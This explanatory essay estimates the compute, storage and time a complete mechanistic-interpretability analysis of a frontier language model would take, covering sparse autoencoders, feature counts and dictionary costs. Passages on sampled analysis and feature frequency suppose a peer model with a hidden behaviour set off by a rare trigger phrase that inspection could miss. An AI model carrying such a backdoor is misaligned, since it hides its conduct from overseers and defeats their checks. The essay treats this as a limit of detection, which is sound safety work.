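# The compute and time needed to analyse every mechanism in a frontier AI model

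## What a complete analysis consists of and how its cost is counted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, using its weights and internal activity as well as its behaviour. In the early 2020s researchers mostly studied very small networks. They have since applied the same methods to production language models and explained fragments of what those models compute, but nobody has analysed a large model completely.

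One reason to estimate the compute and time a complete analysis would take is that AI systems may have to deal with one another. Suppose one system has to decide whether to trust another of its own size. It has a copy of the other's weights, works at machine speed, can run many copies of itself at once, and has roughly as much computing power as was used to make the other system. Whether it could analyse the other system completely before deciding depends on which kinds of work are counted, and even more on what "complete" means.

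### What there is to read in a language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, compares them to trillions of knobs that start at random settings and turn a little with each piece of text.

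The model converts every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers called neurons, suppresses the negative ones, and compresses the result back to the original size. Both parts add their output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the vector at any one of these points for a given token.

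Writing down what each neuron responds to is not enough to read a model, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation assumes that the model represents features, which are properties of the input or of the computation, and that each feature is a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, showed with small artificial networks that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, which they named superposition.

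In a two-dimensional layer, for example, at most two directions can be perpendicular, so five features have to overlap. One arrangement found in the toy networks is a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives about 0.31, even though neither neighbouring feature is active. The two directions further away give negative readings, which are easy to discard. A decoder that subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero recovers the right feature, at a reduced strength of 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms, with a nonlinear decoder removing the interference but shrinking the true values. The trade-off is worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If two neighbours in the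 pentagon are often active together, each one's reading mixes the two features.

It is less certain how far superposition carries over to large models than the confident use of the term suggests. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks. Later work has mostly assumed superposition and looked at whether tools built on it give sensible results, which they often do. Training models whose neurons each stand for a single concept would avoid the need to untangle them, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, judged that this might be impractical without orders of magnitude more compute. In any case, an inspector has to analyse its peer as it was trained.

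### The stages of the work

The analyst first collects activations by running the model on a large body of text and recording the vectors at chosen places inside the model.

From these records the analyst trains dictionaries. A dictionary is a learned set of directions from which activations can be rebuilt using only a few directions at a time, and the usual way to learn one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For an activation x, the SAE computes

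x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

where b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions and each f is zero or positive and gives the strength of one direction. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 of these were active on a token. They called the learned units features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call them latents, to keep what the dictionary has learned apart from what the model actually uses. The distinction affects the bill, since a dictionary can contain latents that match no feature and the model can use features that no latent matches.

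Templeton and colleagues analysed only the residual stream halfway up the model, partly because its vectors are smaller than those inside the MLP and so take less compute to process. A complete analysis has to cover the whole model. McDougall and colleagues covered every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with SAEs in each layer for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. They also added transcoders, sparse networks that imitate how one MLP layer turns its input into its output. Covering a 100-layer model this way would take 300 SAEs and 100 transcoders, even with only one of each at each place.

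Latents have no names at first, so someone has to label them. The labeller looks at the texts on which a latent is most active, proposes a description and checks it. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the highlighted text fitted the latent's description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. They also forced latents to chosen values and watched whether the output changed as the description implied.

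A labelled list doesn't show how the parts interact, so the analyst also needs attribution graphs. An attribution graph covers one prompt and shows how strongly each active latent contributes to other latents and to the output. Transcoders suit this job because, as McDougall and colleagues explain, the direct connections between their latents become linear once the attention patterns are held fixed. The analyst can then compute how much one latent adds to another without disentangling a whole MLP layer each time. Some features seem to spread over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant for these, and its latents read from one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

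The analyst picks out a circuit, a part of the graph claimed to account for some behaviour, and tests the claim by intervening on the model. One such intervention is ablation, which means setting a latent to zero or to a neutral value. If the circuit is right, ablating its parts should change the behaviour, and ablating everything else should not change it much. The strictest standard would also require proving the claim for every possible input, which is harder than all the earlier steps.

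### Three meanings of "complete"

At minimum, a "complete" analysis could mean a labelled catalogue of every feature in the model. An inspector could learn from it what the model can represent, but very little about how the model uses those representations. Templeton and colleagues make this point about the features they found for lying and deception. Knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a model needs to know about lies just to follow a detective story.

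A sampled account covers mechanisms by tracing which features led to the output for each input in a sample, then checking the tracing by intervention. It shows the inspector how the peer reached its answers on those inputs, and how useful this is depends on the sample. If a peer behaves well until a particular phrase appears, a sampled account that never includes the phrase can be correct in every detail and still miss the one mechanism the inspector cares about. The catalogue might list a latent for the phrase, but with a label that seems harmless.

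A guarantee would rule out the trigger, because it covers all inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens, far too many to run the model on each, so a guarantee has to come from reasoning about the weights. It doesn't always require a full catalogue of the model's mechanisms. For example, a proof that the model never produces one specified output would be a guarantee.

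People who say that a model "could be fully understood" seldom specify which of these they mean, though they require vastly different amounts of compute and time. The amount needed for the catalogue depends on the number of features, and the sampled account requires more for every input traced. It is unclear whether any finite estimate can be given for the guarantee.

### Counting the arithmetic

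The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format computers use for fractions. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying a number by a weight and adding the product to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, so a forward pass, the ordinary computation of an output, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

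Training costs more because the model must also run backwards. The backward pass carries the prediction error down through the layers, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and works out a correction for each weight, which takes about 2 more. The total is 6. A model with P parameters trained on D tokens therefore costs about

6 × P × D FLOP

to train. Reading N tokens through the finished model costs 2 × P × N. A single pass over a model's entire training text thus comes to a third of the training compute, and a pass over one per cent of it to a third of one per cent.

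These rules leave out the compute attention uses to compare each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For the model in the worked examples below, this adds about 5 per cent to the forward pass for the last token of an 8,000-token text. For texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, it is too large to ignore.

Developers of the largest models rarely publish P or D. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates training compute from parameter count and dataset size where it can, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. When it has neither, it uses benchmark scores. It tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Published figures for frontier models should be treated as uncertain by about that much, so the sums that follow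 don't need three-digit precision.

### The reference model and its cluster

All worked examples use one hypothetical model with 10^12 parameters, 100 layers and a residual stream 30,000 numbers wide. The sizes fit together. In a common transformer design each MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream is wide, here 120,000, and each layer then holds about 12 × 30,000² parameters, which gives 1.08 × 10^12 for the whole stack. The training text has 8 × 10^13 tokens, or 80 for every parameter. Training costs

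6 × 10^12 × 8 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In September 2026 it still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly the same as the reference model. Internazionale gives a newer and higher figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but warns that such numbers are estimates because the companies do not disclose how they train. If that is right, the reference model has about half the training compute of the real frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months, so the gap is less than half a year of growth.

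The reference model runs on a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 accelerators (chips specialised for this arithmetic). Each sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, around 40 per cent of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip commonly used for comparison. Together they deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and would train the model in 1.2 × 10^7 seconds, or 139 days. This length is plausible, since Epoch AI has argued that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense.

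The hypothetical cluster is about the size of a typical AI data centre, which Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, drawing on Epoch's data, puts at around 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, and those chips were newer and faster than H100s. The largest sites are much bigger. As of November 2026, Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, fifteen times the hypothetical cluster.

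### The cost ratio

Estimates in days or FLOP go out of date quickly. The cost ratio, which is the compute used to analyse a model divided by the compute used to train it, stays useful for longer. It also suits the inspector's situation, because an inspector with a peer's resources is defined as one with enough compute for about one training run. The table converts three cost ratios into compute and time for the reference model. Its last column assumes that each H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 sustains the same 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and that the whole site is used for the analysis.

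| Cost ratio | Compute (FLOP) | Time on the hypothetical cluster | Time on a site the size of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.4 days | 2.2 hours |
| 1 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 139 days | 9 days |
| 100 | 4.8 × 10^28 | 38 years | 2.5 years |

At 0.01 an inspection is routine. The inspector could repeat it for each new version of the peer and hardly notice the expense.

At a ratio of 1, the inspector uses as much compute to analyse its peer as it would to train another one. That is possible as a one-off, if the answer matters enough. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. On Epoch's figure for GPT-4, that is enough to train one reference model a month, or to do one inspection at a ratio of 1, with no compute left for other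 work. Anthropic has said that finding all the features of one of its models with existing methods would take more compute than training the model did, so the catalogue of features alone would put the ratio above 1.

A ratio of 100 is out of reach for a peer. At the fivefold annual growth Epoch reports, training runs a hundred times larger are less than three years away, but the peers that need inspecting will also have grown, so the ratio will stay the same unless the methods improve. Cheaper hardware slowly helps if the model stays the same size. Epoch reports that AI chip performance per dollar is rising by 49 per cent a year, and at that pace a hundredfold fall in price takes between eleven and twelve years.

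Dictionaries and labels are made once per model and can be reused for any number of inputs, but tracing and testing take more compute for each input. A compute ratio therefore means little unless we know how many inputs it covers. It also counts only arithmetic, not storage, the movement of data between chips, or any work that cannot run in parallel.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The reference model is dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts. Each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through a few of them. For these models, the counting rules apply to the active parameters, which are the ones a given token uses. The total parameter count can be several times larger.

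A mixture-of-experts model with 10^12 active parameters and 5 × 10^12 in total, trained on the same text as the reference model, takes the same 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the same 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token to run. But the inspector has nearly five times as many weights to analyse and must also explain the router's choices. Each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens, so gathering enough activations to train a transcoder for every expert means running more text through the model. The residual stream may be no wider, and SAEs trained there might need about the same compute. The MLP layers hold most of the extra weights, and analysing them probably takes more compute. Since training compute stays the same, the ratio of analysis compute to training compute would then rise.

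## How many features there are to find

Finding more features takes more compute for two reasons. In the reference model, each latent in a residual-stream dictionary needs 30,000 numbers to detect its feature and another 30,000 to write the feature's direction into the reconstruction. A standard SAE checks every activation against every latent, so doubling the number of latents doubles the arithmetic per token. A larger dictionary also needs more training text, because the features it adds are rarer. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if each feature must appear a fixed number of times in that text, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Finding ten times as many features would then take about a hundred times as much compute, and every new latent would also need a label.

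Nobody knows how many features a large model has, and its width sets only a very loose limit. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how wide a layer must be to hold m features as directions when at most k of them are active at once. If the features can be read back by any method, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. The next layer of a model can most easily read a feature with a single weighted sum, which a width proportional to k² log m is enough to allow. They also proved that no arrangement can do much better. Their construction uses directions so nearly perpendicular that each active feature shifts the reading of any other by at most ε/k, so k active features together shift it by at most ε, the permitted error.

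Either way, the width needed grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features. If a layer is just wide enough for a million features under this construction, a layer twice as wide has room for about a trillion, with the same number active at once. The number active matters far more, since raising it from 10 to 300 multiplies the width needed for weighted sums by about 900. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate the maximum number of features for a width of 30,000, and a model may have fewer features than its width allows.

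### What a dictionary of 34 million latents missed

Theory doesn't give the number of features, so researchers have had to search for them. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations.

Many of the latents were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was about 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only a little over four times as many live latents. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. Some latents counted as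 dead may have matched rare concepts, since a concept that comes up once in 100 million tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample.

To test coverage, the researchers looked for latents matching things the model clearly had information about. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. For each concept, the researchers took the five latents most active at the end of a prompt naming it and had the model describe what each one responded to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. Even in the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, though the boroughs are fairly well known. The test probably undercounts a little, because it misses a borough's latent if that latent ranks below fifth or gets a vague description.

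Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one over the number of live latents, which is roughly once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. The curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent nearly coincided when the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents. By the same rule, they expected a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens to need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

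The table applies the rule to the reference model, whose training text has 8 × 10^13 tokens.

| How often the concept occurs | Occurrences in the training text | Live latents needed at one place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 12 million tokens | 6.7 million | 1.2 × 10^7 |
| Once in a billion tokens | 80,000 | 10^9 |
| Once in 100 billion tokens | 800 | 10^11 |
| Once in a trillion tokens | 80 | 10^12 |

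A large model can surely learn something from 80,000 examples, and perhaps from 80. Suppose a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour appeared 800 times in the peer's training text. By this rule, the phrase would get its own latent only in a dictionary of about 100 billion live latents, which would contain 6,000 times as many numbers as the model has weights. The last two rows are rough guesses, because they apply the rule at sizes thousands of times larger than anyone has checked.

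The rule may also overstate what an inspector needs. A rare concept doesn't need its own feature, because the model can refer to it by combining common ones. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out. It is also unclear whether the rule depends on how often a concept appears in the SAE's training text or in the model's, since they trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to the model's. If the SAE's text is what matters, an inspector could find a rare feature with a smaller dictionary by training on text that mentions the concept often, but would have to know which concept to look for.

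Templeton and colleagues did not estimate the total number of features, but they thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. Their paper is the source of Anthropic's statement that a full search would take more compute than training, and its wording is "much more compute". They called that requirement untenable and said the field had to find much more efficient algorithms. They gave no calculation for this judgement, which was about the methods of May 2024, but their coverage results support it. They also doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

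No firmer estimate seems to have appeared since, and dictionaries have not obviously grown. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) mentions a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, about half the size of Templeton and colleagues' largest. Much of the research in 2026 is about whether latents are the right things to count, and uses small models and dictionaries of about ten thousand latents.

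### Whether "all the features" is a definite number

Latents and features often don't match one to one, so counting latents doesn't give the number of features. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco. The middle one had two more specific latents in its place, and the largest had eleven. This is called feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also contained latents for new concepts, such as a group for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. The count therefore rises both when known features are split and when new ones are found, and it is hard to say whether Sonnet itself has one San Francisco feature or eleven.

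How much a feature splits also depends on the training method. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the SAE's encoder, which computes the strengths in one step, with a procedure that solves for the best strengths separately for each activation. In the image model CLIP, a small dictionary trained this way had one direction for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six related directions, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Standard SAEs kept almost the same retriever direction at both sizes.

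A related problem makes labels unreliable. Suppose one latent stands for "begins with L" and another for "lion". Both should be active on the word "lion", but the sparsity penalty rises with each active latent. Training can lower the penalty by adding the "begins with L" direction to the "lion" latent and leaving the general latent off. The general latent then has an exception missing from its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and measured it in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. To find out how many latents stood for a first letter, they trained classifiers to recognise the letter from only a few latents. Adding a second latent markedly improved the classifier for L, a sign that the feature had split, but made little difference for N. They found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries.

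So a bigger dictionary can cover more concepts but also make some of its general latents less reliable. This could matter a great deal to an inspector, because a latent labelled "intent to deceive" might stay off in exactly the cases that have their own, more specific latent.

#### Different runs, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAE dictionaries of 131,000 latents on one MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. The dictionaries shared only 30 per cent of their features, though the seed should not matter if training finds features that are really there. They also found that features varied with the seed in several layers of three language models. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations but should not be taken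 as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a single layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between.

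The 75 per cent is hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent, because the models were different and the Llama dictionaries had eight times as many latents. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they were active. Many of the unstable latents responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

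The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but together the latents filled nearly the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Similarly, many different pairs of arrows can describe the same tabletop. Such a region of activation space has no single correct number of features for an SAE to find.

This is only partly reassuring for an inspector, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured the importance of latents on ordinary text. A rare trigger has almost no effect on an average over such text, even if it greatly changes the model's behaviour when it occurs.

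#### Features that are curves

Some features are manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in the activation space, rather than single directions. The days of the week, for example, naturally form a circle, and researchers have found circular representations in language models. An SAE can only approximate a circle with straight directions, so it covers the circle with latents that each respond to one short arc. More latents give shorter arcs and a slightly better score.

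*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how curved features affect a growing dictionary. It assumes that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the error on a curved feature falls as n^−β when n latents cover it. Training reduces the total error most by assigning each additional latent to the feature where it lowers that total most.

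If β is larger than α, the curved features stop gaining much from more latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller than α, latents that could have gone to rare features keep going to common curved features, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents find only about 5.4 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was curved, and about 97 million of the latents went to that feature.

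They didn't establish whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. In their experiments with artificial data, some shapes absorbed thousands of latents, while others stopped absorbing them early. Shapes whose points lay at varying distances from the centre were among those that stopped early, and real features may well have such shapes. But if common curves do behave as in the simulation, a dictionary can grow without limit while containing a smaller and smaller share of distinct features. The frequency rule would then underestimate the number of latents needed for rare concepts.

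### The remainder that dictionaries leave unexplained

No dictionary for a large model reconstructs activations exactly. Researchers call the missing part dark matter. If it consisted only of features the dictionary had not yet learned, its size would show how much work was left, and a large enough dictionary would remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this is true in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

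A linear formula applied to the original activation predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent depending on the dictionary. Another linear formula accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's size. Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. An inspector could therefore use a small dictionary, which takes less compute, to find the passages that a large one is likely to explain poorly. However, the formulas only predict the errors, and can't be used to interpret them or identify any features.

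For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with about 60 latents active per token, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × W^−0.317

where W is the number of latents. This gives 31 per cent unexplained at 16,000 latents and 22 per cent at 1 million. At a billion latents, far beyond the range they measured, it would still be 19 per cent. On this fit, no dictionary of this kind gets below 18.6 per cent, however large it is.

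The linear formula left 12.2 per cent unexplained, and this share was about the same at every dictionary size. Engels and colleagues suggested that features the dictionary had not yet learned were mostly in the linearly predictable part, since only that part shrank as dictionaries grew. At 1 million latents, the 22 per cent would then divide into 12.2 points of nonlinear error, 6.4 points of linear error that persists at any size, and 3.4 points of missing features.

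Those 3.4 points could still contain a very large number of features. A rare feature adds very little to the average variance, so a dictionary would need another 999 million latents to recover 3 of those points, according to the fitted formula. The share of unexplained variance is therefore almost no guide to how many features are missing.

The nonlinear error seems to differ in kind from the linear error. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on it, the results were less accurate and harder to interpret than when they trained on the linear error. But leaving the nonlinear error out of the activations made the model's predictions worse in proportion to the error's size, so an inspector can't dismiss it as harmless noise.

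Some of the remainder comes from the SAE's encoder. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a standard encoder, which takes one weighted sum per latent and then applies a simple cut-off, can't recover every sparse combination of features correctly, even when the activation contains enough information to do so. So even if a dictionary has the right directions, the encoder can still compute the wrong strengths. Solving for the strengths separately for each activation avoids this but takes more compute per token. When Engels and colleagues tried this kind of method on their dictionaries, the reconstruction improved but the nonlinear error fell only slightly, so the encoder is probably not the main cause of that error.

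### Signs that a dictionary is incomplete

The most direct check is to repeat the London test. The inspector asks the model to list things it can describe, then looks for a latent for each. If one is missing, the dictionary has no separate entry for that concept, although the model may represent it with a combination of other features. Finding a latent for every concept is weaker evidence that the dictionary is complete, because the test covers only concepts the inspector thought of.

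Training a larger dictionary tests for concepts nobody thought of. If new ones keep appearing, as the earthquake latents did, the smaller dictionary was incomplete. If the larger dictionary only splits old latents, the search may be nearly finished, but in Michaud and colleagues' simulation the result would look much the same with most of the features still missing. To help tell these cases apart, researchers can check whether large groups of latents point in almost the same direction, as they should when they cover a simple curve.

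Comparing dictionaries from different seeds could give an estimate of the total number of features. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two dictionaries of equal size share 30 per cent of their latents, the estimated total is 3.3 times the size of one dictionary, or about 440,000 for Paulo and Belrose's Llama layer. This method assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. SAEs find common features much more easily, so the true total could be far higher. It could also be lower if the two runs describe the same regions with different directions.

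Agreement between runs is still one of the better signs available that a dictionary is right. Choi and colleagues created artificial activations from known lists of features and trained several kinds of SAE on them. Agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with how well the dictionaries matched the true list, though they cautioned that agreement alone does not prove a dictionary is right. The number of directions that recur also depends on the method. In CLIP, with 12,288 directions in each dictionary, about 9,000 recurred across seeds with Choi and colleagues' method, compared with about 4,000 with a standard SAE. They have not yet tried the method on models with billions of parameters.

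Their artificial data also show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. The activations had 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active at a time. When there were 3,072 true features, a common type of SAE recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between learned and true directions. With 12,288, the similarity fell to 0.18, so the dictionary was almost entirely wrong, but it still explained 40 per cent of the variance. Choi and colleagues' own method recovered nearly all the features in all 16 versions of the test.

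They could score the methods this way only because they had made up the features themselves. A real model comes with no true list of features to compare against, and none of these checks detects a feature that is never active on the inspector's text. Such a feature causes no reconstruction error there, and an SAE trained on that text cannot learn it, whatever the SAE's size or seed.

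## Compute and storage for training the dictionaries

The number of features is unknown, so an estimate of the compute and storage needed to find them has to treat the number of latents as a variable. The calculation is simple for any given number, and Google DeepMind has published enough about its own dictionaries to check the result against the resources it actually used.

### The cost of one dictionary

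For an activation x of d numbers, an SAE's encoder computes the strengths f of F latents, and its decoder turns them into the reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc is a table with one row of d numbers per latent, used to compute that latent's reading, and the function σ sets low readings to zero. W_dec is a table of the directions, also d numbers each, and the b's are constant vectors. Training minimises the average of

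‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents and λ is the penalty for each one.

Versions of the SAE differ mainly in σ. In Google DeepMind's JumpReLU version, each latent stays off when its reading is below a learned threshold. OpenAI's TopK version keeps the k highest readings and needs no penalty. The choice barely changes the amount of arithmetic in one training run, but it can change the number of runs, because analysts who use a penalty may have to try several values of λ to reach the intended sparsity.

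The two tables hold 2dF numbers between them, and the b's add almost nothing. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training on T activations costs

6 × 2dF × T = 12dFT FLOP.

This is a slight overcount, because no layers beneath the encoder need the error passed down to them. A program that skips this step uses only 10dFT.

A presentation is one showing of one activation to the SAE. If training uses r presentations per latent, an SAE with F latents needs T = rF presentations, and the training compute is 12drF². Because compute grows with the square of F, ten times as many latents require a hundred times as much compute.

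### What published dictionaries cost

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. This took over 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the same compute as about 15 per cent of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to generate the larger model's predictions that the 9B model learned from.

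A fifth of GPT-3's training compute is nearly equal to 15 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10^22. Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 15 per cent of that is 6.5 × 10^22.

The formula gives nearly the same answer. At each of 126 places in the 9B model, whose residual stream is 3,584 numbers wide, Lieberum and colleagues trained a dictionary of 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens. One of these costs

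12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 8 × 10^9 = 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP,

and all 126 cost 5.7 × 10^21. Adding one dictionary of every other size and place on their list brings the sum to about 1.2 × 10^22. But they released over 2,000 SAEs, covering a little over 400 combinations of size and place, so there were about five versions of each with different sparsity. Five times 1.2 × 10^22 is 6 × 10^22. Such close agreement is partly luck, since this sum treats every place in a model as equally wide and includes no failed or exploratory runs.

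Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch for a 131,072-latent SAE in 45 milliseconds, running at about 51 per cent of their peak rate. The 40 per cent assumed for the hypothetical cluster is therefore achievable for this kind of work.

A project with a compute ratio of 0.15 trained five versions of the dictionary at most places in the 9B model, each with no more than 131,072 latents. By the frequency rule, a dictionary of that size has separate latents mainly for concepts that occur at least once in 130,000 tokens.

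Storage was as much of a burden as compute. Lieberum and colleagues saved activations at 32 bits per number, so 8 billion activations from one place in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes. The whole project took about 20 pebibytes, or 22.5 petabytes (PB). Because an SAE is so shallow, each training step is very short, and a single run on the 9B model had to read more than a gibibyte per second to avoid waiting for data. They therefore built servers that read each activation from disk once and passed it to several training runs. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate them once.

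The successor project, Gemma Scope 2, covered all five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In December 2025, McDougall and colleagues reported that the project had stored about 110 PB of data and trained over 10^12 parameters. The five models have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the dictionaries have more than 20 times as many parameters as the models. No figure for the total compute seems to have been published.

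#### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per latent. The dictionary covers one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model.

Only 7 per cent of the latents in Gao and colleagues' dictionary were dead, compared with 65 per cent in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues' dictionary therefore has about 15 million live latents, while Templeton and colleagues' has 12 million despite being twice the size. Gao and colleagues credited the low share of dead latents to starting each latent's encoder row as a copy of its decoder direction, and to adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. Having fewer dead latents reduces wasted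 compute, because a standard SAE does as much arithmetic for a dead latent as for a live one.

They also measured how the error falls as compute rises. If C is the compute spent on the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's own training compute, the best achievable share of unexplained variance was about

0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084.

At C = 10^−5, roughly where their measurements end, this gives 24 per cent. At C = 1, where one layer's dictionary takes as much compute as the whole of GPT-4, it gives 15 per cent. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude and may well be wrong, but it suggests that adding compute alone reduces the average error very slowly. At equal sparsity, larger models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

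When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in a layer of GPT-4 with the dictionary's reconstructions, the remaining error worsened GPT-4's predictions to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

#### Larger open models

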